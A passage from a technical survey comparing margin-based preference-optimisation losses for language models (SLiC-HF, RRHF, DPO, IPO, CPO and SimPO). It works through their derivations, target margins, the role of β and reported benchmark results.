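Responses of unequal length cause a larger problem, because every additional token lowers the sum. Suppose the average log-probability is −1 per token in both responses. If the chosen response has 60 tokens and the rejected one has 40, the gap starts at −20 and the hinge loss is 21. If the lengths are swapped, the gap starts at +20 and the pair has no effect on the model. Among such pairs, the model therefore learns only from those in which people preferred the longer response.

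RRHF (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a method from the same period, avoids this by averaging each response's token log-probabilities. It also sets the target margin to zero, because the results were good without one and tuning it took time. The loss is then zero whenever the responses are in the right order, however small the gap between their scores. It is also zero when the scores are equal, though a supervised term on the best response helps to separate them.

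The main RRHF experiment trained Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. In a human evaluation, RRHF won 27 comparisons with PPO, lost 25 and tied 48. The ranking loss accounted for most of the improvement in the average reward model score, which was −1.18 before training, −1.14 with only the supervised term and −1.03 with both terms.

*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the average over tokens but restores a positive target margin, and has no supervised term or reference model. Between steps 200 and 400, the share of pairs that had passed the target, and so no longer affected training, rose from 48% to 58%. Raising the target improved the model's responses up to a point and then made them worse, even though the average gap kept widening. *RePO* recommends a default target of 0.5 per token, which amounts to a total gap of 100 for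 two 200-token responses, compared with SLiC-HF's 1.

### SLiC-HF against reinforcement learning

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on summaries of Reddit posts. They had 117,000 training posts with reference summaries and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries written by other models. They used the comparisons to train an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, which takes two summaries and picks the better one. Its choices matched human preferences on 73.2% of held-out pairs, compared with 71.3% for a reward model that scores each summary separately.

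The 770-million-parameter model they wanted to improve then generated eight summaries of each post. The ranking model compared these in a knockout tournament, which gave seven preference pairs per post for the hinge loss with δ = 1. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues also tried a simpler "direct" version that applied the loss to the human comparisons.

For the main human evaluation, three raters compared four summaries of each of 100 posts.

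| Summary | Chosen as best | Average quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 13% | 3.17 |
| Supervised model | 5% | 3.10 |
| Supervised model, trained further on the best of its own summaries | 5% | 3.32 |
| SLiC-HF | 73% | 3.82 |

Raters had no preference in the remaining 4% of cases. The third row matters most because that model also learned from the ranking model's top choices, but never from the rejected summaries. SLiC-HF's large difference from that model suggests that it helps to train on comparisons with worse summaries.

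The team also compared SLiC-HF with a 6-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained with PPO. Raters preferred SLiC-HF's summaries 66% to 34%. When the separate-scoring reward model replaced the ranking model, they preferred SLiC-HF 56% to 44%, a difference that was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF's summaries were also longer, at 37 words against 33, and the two methods did about equally well among summaries of similar length. The experiment shows that a much smaller model trained with a simple loss could match one trained with PPO, but not that the hinge loss is better than reinforcement learning. SLiC-HF also needed about a quarter of PPO's memory for model weights during training, because PPO usually keeps four models loaded.

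SLiC-HF raised the average summary length from 24 words to about 38. In the direct version, length never stopped increasing. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues suspect this happened because the human-labelled summaries, which came from other models, differed too much from their own model's. The hinge loss's bias towards pairs with a longer chosen response may also have contributed.

### The hinge with a reference model

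The version in use today comes from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). They dropped the supervised term, which had brought no significant improvement, and divided each response's likelihood by its likelihood under a frozen reference model. Every pair then starts with a gap of zero, regardless of response length. They also multiplied the log-likelihood ratios by 0.05 before applying a target of 1, so the unscaled gap must reach 20 for the loss to fall to zero. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the training library TRL offers a reference-normalised hinge as an option in its DPO trainer.

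### Margin ranking and DPO on word substitution

Liu and Henao (2025), in *Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking*, compared BRIO's rank-based margins with DPO on the much smaller task of suggesting better words for a sentence. They trained BERT, which predicts missing words, to rank five candidate words in the same order as BARTScore, an automatic measure of text quality. "Alignment" below is the similarity between the model's predictions and BARTScore, and "quality" compares BARTScore with and without the substitutions. Both are averages over four datasets, and higher is better.

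| Training | Alignment | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Margin ranking | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| DPO on neighbouring candidates | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Margin ranking plus average-score term | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Margin ranking gave better alignment than DPO did but worse substitutions, and even the original BERT suggested better words than the margin-ranked model. Liu and Henao attribute this to the ranking loss, which depends only on the order of the candidates, so a model can rank a poor set of words perfectly. Adding a term that rewards a high average BARTScore solved the problem. Like SLiC-HF's supervised term, it supplies information that a loss on score gaps lacks. These results rely on BARTScore for both training and evaluation, and results on single words are weak evidence about long responses.

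### A hinge for small models

Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, tried the hinge on a model with only 500 million parameters. Besides a hinge version of DPO, they tested APO-hinge-zero, which gives each response its own target:

loss = max(0, m − βr(chosen)) + max(0, m + βr(rejected))

Here r is the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The loss reaches zero only if the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, so lowering both probabilities cannot bring it to zero. The test used 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the responses with those of an older OpenAI model.

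| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| DPO with hinge | 34.6% | 16.4% |
| APO-zero, without hinge | 34.0% | 15.7% |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.0% | 17.1% |

Both hinge versions scored higher than their smooth counterparts, but the standard deviation of each score was about 1.7 points, so the differences could be due to chance. Yao and colleagues suggest that easy pairs, many of which favour the longer answer, reach the target early and stop contributing to the loss, so the model then learns from pairs in which the preferred answer can't be identified by length alone.

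Their own observations cast doubt on this explanation. In early experiments with β = 0.1, the setting they used, most pairs never reached the target. With m = 1, a chosen response would have to become e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the reference model before its half of the loss reached zero. When they raised β to 1 or more, the hinge loss reached zero so early that training stalled. They did not measure how many pairs of each length still had a nonzero loss, which would test the explanation directly.

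## DPO and IPO: the reference model's gap and a fixed target

The hinge versions of DPO take their scores from a derivation that starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model r and then train a policy π to earn high reward without moving far from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before preference training:

maximise: average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

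The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses y sampled from the policy π. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model π_ref.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to solve this problem without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The argument for a single prompt follows.

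1. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into −β times the average of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β))].
2. Dividing π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) by its sum over all responses, Z, gives a probability distribution π*. The objective becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is best when π equals π*, so the optimal policy is π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z.
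3. Z sums over every possible response, which makes it too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
4. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another.
5. Putting the policy in place of π* and the reward difference into the logistic loss gives DPO:

u = β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

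loss = −log σ(u)

Each of the two terms in u is an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this form can represent any reward function up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did and matched or beat existing methods on summarisation and dialogue.

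### The reference gap as a target margin

Let g be the policy's log-likelihood gap, log π(chosen) − log π(rejected), and g_ref the same gap for the reference model. Rearranging the terms gives

loss = −log σ(βg − βg_ref)

The DPO loss is Llama 2's shifted logistic loss with β log π(y) as the score and βg_ref as the target margin, where g_ref is the reference model's log-likelihood of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The target comes from the reference model instead of a rating, and it is negative whenever that model gives the rejected response the higher likelihood.

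In the following example, β is 0.1 and training has widened the gap by 10 on each of three pairs.

| Reference gap | Policy gap | Score gap u | DPO loss | More likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 0.31 | Chosen |
| −5 | 5 | 1 | 0.31 | Chosen |
| −50 | −40 | 1 | 0.31 | Rejected |

The loss is the same in all three rows, although the policy still strongly favours the rejected response in the third. DPO trainers usually log the share of pairs with a positive u, so all three rows count as correct.

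Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out where perfect training would lead. If a share α of annotators prefers the chosen response, the optimal policy's gap is

g* = g_ref + log(α / (1 − α)) / β

With α = 0.75 and β = 0.1, the optimum adds 11 to the reference gap. That reverses a gap of −5 but not one of −50, so even perfect training would leave the third pair in the wrong order.

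Actual models fall far short of this optimum. On one validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO gave the chosen response the higher likelihood in only 42% of pairs, or 54% after correcting for length. The uncorrected figure is lower partly because people often choose the longer response. At the median β that Chen and colleagues considered, perfect training would have reached about 99% without the correction and 98% with it. They found that DPO rarely reversed the reference model's order.

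Cho's *Continued musing on DPO* gives the reference gap its own coefficient γ and replaces the logistic loss with a hinge, max(0, γg_ref − βg). With γ = 0, the policy learns from every pair it misorders. With γ much larger than β, the loss on a pair the reference model orders correctly reaches zero only when the policy's gap is much larger than the reference's. If the reference model misorders the pair, the loss is zero from the start, because training normally starts from the reference model. The policy then learns almost entirely from pairs it already orders correctly.

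In ordinary DPO, where γ = β, the logistic loss starts at 0.69 with a gradient weight of 0.5 on every pair. Cho suggests that ordinary DPO also starts with a loss near zero and so learns very little, but that holds for the hinge loss, not the logistic. The asymmetry appears in the logistic loss when γ exceeds β. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the starting weights are 0.62 and 0.38 for reference gaps of 5 and −5, and 0.99 and 0.01 for gaps of 50 and −50.

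### What β does

Let the shift Δ = g − g_ref be how far training has moved the log-likelihood gap. DPO's implied probability for the chosen response is σ(βΔ), and the gradient of its loss with respect to the gap has size β × σ(−βΔ). So β affects both the probability implied by a given shift and the size of each update.

| β | Shift that implies 75% | Gradient at the start | Gradient at a shift of 10 | Probability at a shift of 10 |
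|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 99% |

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that a very small β can keep the policy close to the reference model, although practitioners usually expect a smaller β to let it move further away. With a fixed learning rate and plain gradient descent on a 4-billion-parameter model, the final KL rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still smaller values the policy barely moved.

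Kruzhilov explains this with a threshold t, below which gradients are too small to matter. Training on a pair stops when the shift reaches log(β/t − 1) / β. If β is below 2t, the gradient is below t from the first step. The shift is largest at β ≈ 4.6t and shrinks above that. The measured curve has this shape, but Kruzhilov estimated t from the same runs, so the match is not an independent test. AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradients, hides much of the effect unless β is very small.

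DPO's loss values are also misleading when β varies, because they depend only on the product βΔ. Two runs with β = 0.01 and 0.02, and learning rates to match, had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL differed by a factor of about 3 and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 points. Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant, which keeps the same minimum but removes the leading factor of β from the gradient. This makes tuning easier to interpret, but with the learning rate rescaled to compensate, eight paired runs showed no significant difference from ordinary DPO.

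*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts β during training. As the shift grows, it lowers β to keep the average score gap, and with it the gradient weight, near a set level. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 19.2% to 22.7%, compared with 20.3% for the best schedule fixed in advance. Holding the average gap constant also keeps the implied probability roughly constant, so this probability reflects the chosen setting more than agreement among annotators.

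### Consistent labels defeat the KL penalty

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near the reference model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) points out that the penalty has no effect on the optimum when labels are unanimous. The log odds of a 100% preference are infinite and remain infinite when divided by β, so the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability, however large β is.

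A pair can get unanimous labels from a few annotators even when people disagree about it. If 80% of people prefer response A, three annotators will all choose A 51% of the time.

RLHF has some protection against this. A reward model trained on the same labels should also have infinite reward gaps at its optimum, but in practice regularisation keeps its rewards finite, so the KL penalty can limit the policy's drift from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. Stopping DPO training early still limits the drift.

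### IPO's fixed target

They trace the problem to the log odds. Their general objective is to maximise the average of Ψ(p), minus τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one drawn from the model that generated the data, and τ plays the role of β. If Ψ is the log odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. With this Ψ, raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases Ψ(p) about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

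Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets Ψ(p) = p, so the same two improvements are worth 0.009 and 0.41. At the optimum, the shift between two responses equals the difference between their average win rates, divided by τ. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no shift can exceed 1/τ, even with unanimous labels.

The training loss uses single labels in place of win rates. Taking the chosen response first gives the pair a target shift of 1/τ, and taking it second gives a target of 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

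½(Δ − 1/τ)² + ½Δ² = (Δ − 1/(2τ))² + a constant

IPO therefore has a fixed target of 1/(2τ) for the shift. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's must become e^5, or about 148, times what it was under the reference model. If the shift exceeds the target, minimizing the squared loss reduces it. When 75%, 99% or 100% of annotators agree on an isolated pair, IPO settles at shifts of 2.5, 4.9 and 5. DPO with β = 0.1 settles at 11 for 75% agreement and 46 for 99%, and has no finite optimum for 100%.

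IPO's target applies to the shift from the reference model's gap, not to the policy's own gap. With a reference gap of −50 and τ = 0.1, the target corresponds to a policy gap of −45, so IPO can leave pairs in the wrong order, as DPO can.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared the two methods on toy problems in which the policy chooses among a few actions instead of writing text. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of these comparisons, using three actions. The data always rank action 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and 1 above 3, and the reference policy chooses uniformly. DPO kept raising the probability of action 1 at any β, while IPO stopped at a mixed policy. Solving IPO's loss for this case gives probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at τ = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at τ = 0.1. The fixed target therefore always limits how far the policy drifts, but the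 policy stays close to the reference only if τ is large enough.

The example suits IPO because no label contradicts another and the policy can fit every pair. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) names another advantage, that IPO can model cyclic preferences. IPO's objective is well defined without the Bradley–Terry model. But if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly, each response has the same average win rate, so minimising IPO's loss leaves the policy at the reference, as does minimising DPO's.

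### One family of losses

DPO, IPO and SLiC normalised by a reference model all apply a function f to the same score gap, u = βΔ. Liu and colleagues showed that f is the logistic loss for DPO and the hinge loss for normalised SLiC. Tang and colleagues added IPO, for which f(u) = (u − 1)² with β = 2τ, and showed that other convex functions that slope downward at u = 0 also give usable losses.

Early in training, when u is small, every smooth loss in the family resembles a squared loss:

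f(u) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)u + ½f″(0)u²

The linear term widens the gap, and the quadratic term pulls the policy back towards the reference. The ratio of the second effect to the first, f″(0) / |f′(0)|, is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss. DPO therefore needs about twice the β in this notation for the same relative pull towards the reference. The difference grows later in training because the logistic loss flattens out while the squared loss starts to rise.

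DPO and IPO restrain the policy somewhat differently from the original KL penalty. The quadratic term acts on responses in the dataset, whereas KL depends on responses sampled from the policy, so a policy can stay close to the reference on the training pairs and still change elsewhere. In a summarisation experiment, Tang and colleagues found that the quadratic term and KL moved together when β was large but much less closely when it was small.

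They then trained policies with six losses and many values of β, and judged the results with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. Quality first rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference, and the best results were similar for all six losses. The squared loss worked best with β near 1, and most of the others with β near 10. IPO's bound on drift gave it no clear advantage once each loss had a suitable β.

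Two comparisons from 2026 are less favourable to IPO. Qu and colleagues report length-controlled win rates of 8.6% for IPO and 19.2% for DPO on the Llama model, and 14.9% and 17.2% on a Qwen model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, report 20.4% for IPO and 25.1% for DPO. Both teams used IPO as a baseline for a new method and, unlike the experiment with six losses, neither comparison shows how β affects the results.

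Gaikwad groups objectives that give the same ordering of responses and the same optimal decisions. Ten methods, including DPO, fall into one class, while IPO and SLiC-HF each have a different form. Methods in the same class can still differ in confidence. For example, cDPO, which is in DPO's class, assumes that a share ε of labels is wrong. Its gradient is zero when σ(βΔ) = 1 − ε, so with ε = 0.1 training stops widening the score gap βΔ at about 2.2, even if the labels are unanimous.

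### A margin from constrained RLHF

None of these losses guarantees that the policy will give the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues examine when the optimal RLHF policy would do so. Its gap is g_ref plus the reward difference divided by β, so the gap is negative if the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough.

They conclude that DPO and RLHF then optimise different objectives, because RLHF has a finite optimum while DPO keeps widening the gap. But DPO keeps widening the gap because the labels are unanimous, regardless of which response the reference model prefers. When the labels occur in their true proportions, the formula from Chen and colleagues gives both methods the same optimum, even on pairs that the optimum leaves in the wrong order. A poor reference model is therefore a problem for both methods.

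Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), changes the original problem. It adds γ times the average of g over the preference pairs to the RLHF objective, and so rewards the policy directly for favouring chosen responses. Repeating the DPO derivation gives a target margin on top of the reference gap:

loss = −log σ(β(g − g_ref) − m), with m = γ × (1/π_ref(chosen) + 1/π_ref(rejected))

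In the exact derivation, m contains the optimal policy's probabilities. Yang and colleagues replace them with the reference model's probabilities so that the margin stays fixed during training. They prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, a large enough γ ensures that every training pair is ranked correctly at the optimum. The required γ depends on the worst pair in the data and on true reward differences, which are unknown in practice.

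The formula is hard to apply literally to long responses. A response with a log-likelihood of −40 has a probability of about 4 × 10^(−18), so with γ = 0.25 the margin would exceed 10^16 and the gradient weight would be 1 on every such pair. A practical version must rescale the probabilities, for example by averaging over tokens. The paper's simplified formula for the effective target, g_ref + 2γ/β, amounts to setting both probabilities to 1. With γ = 0.25 and β = 0.1, it raises the target by only 5.

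That is small compared with the reference gaps Yang and colleagues measured on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a standard deviation of 47. They estimate that RLHF's optimum would misorder 45.5% of the pairs at β = 0.1. This estimate depends on the scale of the rewards. The average reward difference was about 0.02, or a 50.5% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula, so the 45.5% is close to the share of pairs with a negative reference gap.

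On ordinary data, CPO did slightly better than DPO, with length-controlled win rates of 26.6% and 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%. The difference was much larger when the team used deliberately poor reference models, made by fine-tuning on the rejected responses from part of the data. That test used a newer judge model for AlpacaEval 2, so its results are not comparable with the 26.6% and 25.1%.

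| Share of data used to spoil the reference | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The win rate also depended on the size of the margin, γ. With the normal reference model and the newer judge, it was about 26% at γ = 0.10 and 0.15, peaked at 34.0% at γ = 0.25, and stayed between 30.9% and 32.9% for larger values up to 0.40.

A stricter version requires the policy's gap to reach a minimum γ on every pair. A smooth formula raises the target only where the reference gap is too small. When the transition is sharp, the target is the larger of g_ref and γ. The theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model, independent preference samples, a policy flexible enough to come close to the target gaps, and training that ends near the best such policy.

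Yang and colleagues did not test this version, but they tested a very similar baseline that replaces negative reference gaps with zero and then applies DPO. Its target is therefore the larger of g_ref and 0. It scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO, which suggests that correcting only the pairs with a negative reference gap isn't enough.

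## SimPO: one target margin for every pair

DPO takes a separate target for each pair from the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model and gave every pair the same target. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) scores a response by β times its average log-probability per token and puts the score gap into a shifted logistic loss:

u = β × (average log-probability of the chosen response − average log-probability of the rejected one)

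loss = −log σ(u − γ)

The constant γ is the target margin.

Meng and colleagues wanted the training score to match the probabilities the policy uses to generate text. DPO's score also depends on a reference model, which is not used in generation. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs. SimPO also took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than standard DPO, though DPO could match the memory saving by computing the reference model's probabilities separately.

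Averaging the score over tokens, as RRHF does, removes the length bias of SLiC-HF's summed score. It also divides each response's gradient by the response's length, so long responses no longer dominate an update.

### The size of the target

Dividing γ by β gives the target per token. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the chosen response's average log-probability must be higher by 0.5 nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Its tokens must then be e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable on average. Meng and colleagues tuned β and γ separately for each training setup:

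| Setup | β | γ | Target per token (nats) | Probability ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 |

Training does not stop at the target margin, because the gradient weight there is still 0.5. The margin also inflates confidence, as in any shifted logistic loss. With γ = 1.6, 75% agreement among annotators becomes a predicted probability of 91%.

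### Results in four setups

The experiments used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the Base setups, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the raw model on dialogues, then trained it with each loss on the existing preference pairs in UltraFeedback. In the Instruct setups, they started from the developers' chat models. They had each model generate five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt and used the ranking model PairRM to pick the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. They tuned the hyperparameters of every method, including the learning rate.

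The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

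(The paper's detailed results give 12.1% for SLiC-HF on Llama-3-Base.) SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, well above the standard deviation of a single win rate (at most 1.4 points). It led IPO by even more. IPO also has a constant target, so a constant target can't fully explain SimPO's lead. On Arena-Hard, SimPO beat DPO by 7.5 points on Llama-3-Base but by only 1.2 on Llama-3-Instruct, where the confidence intervals overlapped.

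Better labels also eliminated the difference between SimPO and DPO in raw win rate. When a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, replaced PairRM for Llama-3-Instruct, both methods scored 47.5%. SimPO's answers were about a tenth shorter, so it led 53.7% to 48.2% after the length correction.

### How much the margin contributes

To separate the two parts of the design, Meng and colleagues removed one at a time:

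| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |

Removing length normalisation lowered the score by 9.6 points on Mistral-Base and 13.0 on Mistral-Instruct, far more than removing the margin did. Without it, the models wrote long, repetitive text, and pairs with a shorter chosen response had a negative gap after training. The margin accounts for 4.7 points of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO on Mistral-Base, but only 1.2 of 5.3 on Mistral-Instruct, where a smaller effect is unsurprising because the tuned γ was only 0.3.

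Adding the same two parts to DPO had similar effects on Mistral-Base. Length normalisation raised DPO from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost SimPO's score, while a constant margin raised it only to 15.2%. On Mistral-Instruct, however, length normalisation lowered DPO from 26.8% to 21.7%, and the margin lowered it to 23.0%. Meng and colleagues suggest that DPO gains nothing from γ because the reference gap already gives each pair a target. That explains why the margin did not help, but not why it lowered the Mistral-Instruct score by 3.8 points.

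The SimPO paper also varied γ on Mistral-Base. As γ increased, the model ranked a larger share of held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. A developer who chose γ by ranking accuracy would therefore set it too high. Larger margins also spread out the score gaps and made the chosen responses less likely on average. The loss allows the likelihood of chosen responses to fall because, like SLiC-HF's hinge, it depends only on the gap.

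### A home advantage or a threshold for ties

In a footnote, Meng and colleagues say that the margin is known as a "home advantage" in Bradley–Terry models. A home advantage is a bonus h for a position fixed before the contest, such as playing at home or appearing first on an annotator's screen. Let u now be the score of A minus the score of B, with A at home:

P(A wins) = σ(u + h), P(B wins) = σ(−u − h)

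These two probabilities sum to 1. SimPO's loss instead uses

P(A wins) = σ(u − γ), P(B wins) = σ(−u − γ)

Here γ counts against A if A wins and against B if B wins. No fixed position behaves like that. As in any shifted logistic loss, the two probabilities sum to less than 1. Write a and b for e raised to each score, and θ for e^γ. The win probabilities become a / (a + θb) and b / (b + θa), and what remains is

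1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins) = (θ² − 1)ab / [(a + θb)(b + θa)]

This remainder equals the probability of a tie in a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that a judge in this model declares a tie when the difference is too small for them to detect. SimPO's γ corresponds to the detection threshold on the scale of scores, and e^γ corresponds to the model's tie parameter.

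Statisticians treat the two ideas as separate extensions of the Bradley–Terry model, as in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014). The home-advantage reading has still spread. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) uses it for its own margin and mentions Rao and Kupper's model only as a way to handle ties.

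If γ is interpreted as a tie parameter, it determines how often people would call two equally good responses a tie. That probability is (θ − 1) / (θ + 1), where θ = e^γ. It is 15% for γ = 0.3 and 66% for γ = 1.6. Chen, Yang and colleagues assume 50%, which corresponds to γ = 1.10.

SimPO's training data contain no ties, however, so they cannot determine γ. Lowering γ reduces the loss on every pair, so training would keep lowering it if it were adjustable, and the designer has to set it by hand. The lack of ties also makes the gaps too wide, even if the tie model is correct. Suppose the true threshold is 1 and A wins 75% of the decisive comparisons (those that don't end in a tie). A model trained on all the comparisons, including ties, would settle at a gap of 0.76. A model trained only on the decisive comparisons settles at 1.78, which under the tie model means that A wins 92% of the decisive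 comparisons.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of adding tied pairs when training translation models with DPO. They treated the pairs with the largest difference in automatic quality scores as clear preferences and those with the smallest as ties. Ordinary DPO trained on the clear pairs produced a model whose own score gap on the tied pairs averaged near zero but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so it scored one translation much higher than the other in many of them. A version with Rao and Kupper's tie term, trained on both kinds of pair, reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. It translated about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs and stayed closer to the reference model. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as if they were clear preferences made its translations worse.

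### Later comparisons with DPO

SimPO's advantage over DPO has held up fairly well on AlpacaEval 2 after the length correction, but poorly elsewhere. Sun (2026) reran both methods as baselines for a new one in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 44.0% for SimPO and 41.8% for DPO. On Gemma-2-9B, Google's chat model, it was 73.1% for SimPO and 66.9% for DPO. DPO gave longer answers and had the higher raw win rate on both models, by 1.8 and 4.3 points.

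Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *ξ-DPO*. Their method, ξ-DPO, replaces SimPO's β and γ with a single setting. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with raw win rates in brackets.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.2% (38.1%) | 43.8% (38.0%) | 47.1% (39.1%) |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 51.9% (50.8%) | 55.6% (49.6%) | 57.5% (50.5%) |
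| Mistral-Instruct | 20.3% (17.9%) | 30.2% (32.1%) | 33.2% (36.5%) |
| Gemma-2 | 70.4% (66.9%) | 72.4% (65.0%) | 75.4% (67.5%) |

SimPO clearly won on both measures only with Mistral. Both teams also used preference data from the original SimPO experiments, so these results are weak evidence of how SimPO would perform on other data.

SimPO did less well in broader tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training chat models, compared the losses by training an early 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and averaging its scores over benchmarks that included maths, knowledge, coding and safety.

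| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Both SimPO runs made the model worse. A better SimPO setting may exist, because the team tried SimPO only twice, and scores across its six length-normalised DPO runs varied by more than 10 points. The team chose length-normalised DPO for its final models, which kept SimPO's length normalisation, the part that had mattered most in the ablations, but not its constant margin.

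Meng and colleagues had seen similar declines. After they released their Llama 3 model, users reported that it had become worse at specific skills. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had fallen from 78.5% to 57.4%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 61.7% to 54.9%. Halving the learning rate kept both scores near their starting values but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result from 53.7% to 44.6%. Gemma 2 did not show this trade-off. The problem also occurs with DPO, which reduced accuracy on GSM8K by about as much as SimPO did in the original Llama-3-Instruct setup.

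SimPO's results on small models are mixed. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores over eight task categories. SimPO scored higher than DPO on Llama-3.2-3B (6.62 vs. 6.45), but on SmolLM-3B it scored 4.59, below both DPO (4.70) and the untrained baseline (4.84).

### Training without a reference model

SimPO has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the policy stayed reasonably close anyway, and they attribute this to small learning rates, varied training data and the robustness of language models. They warn that, in principle, a model could reach a low loss while its text got worse.

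Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, looked for a theory that would explain this stability. They changed the RLHF objective by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many responses:

maximise: average of r(y) + α × entropy of π

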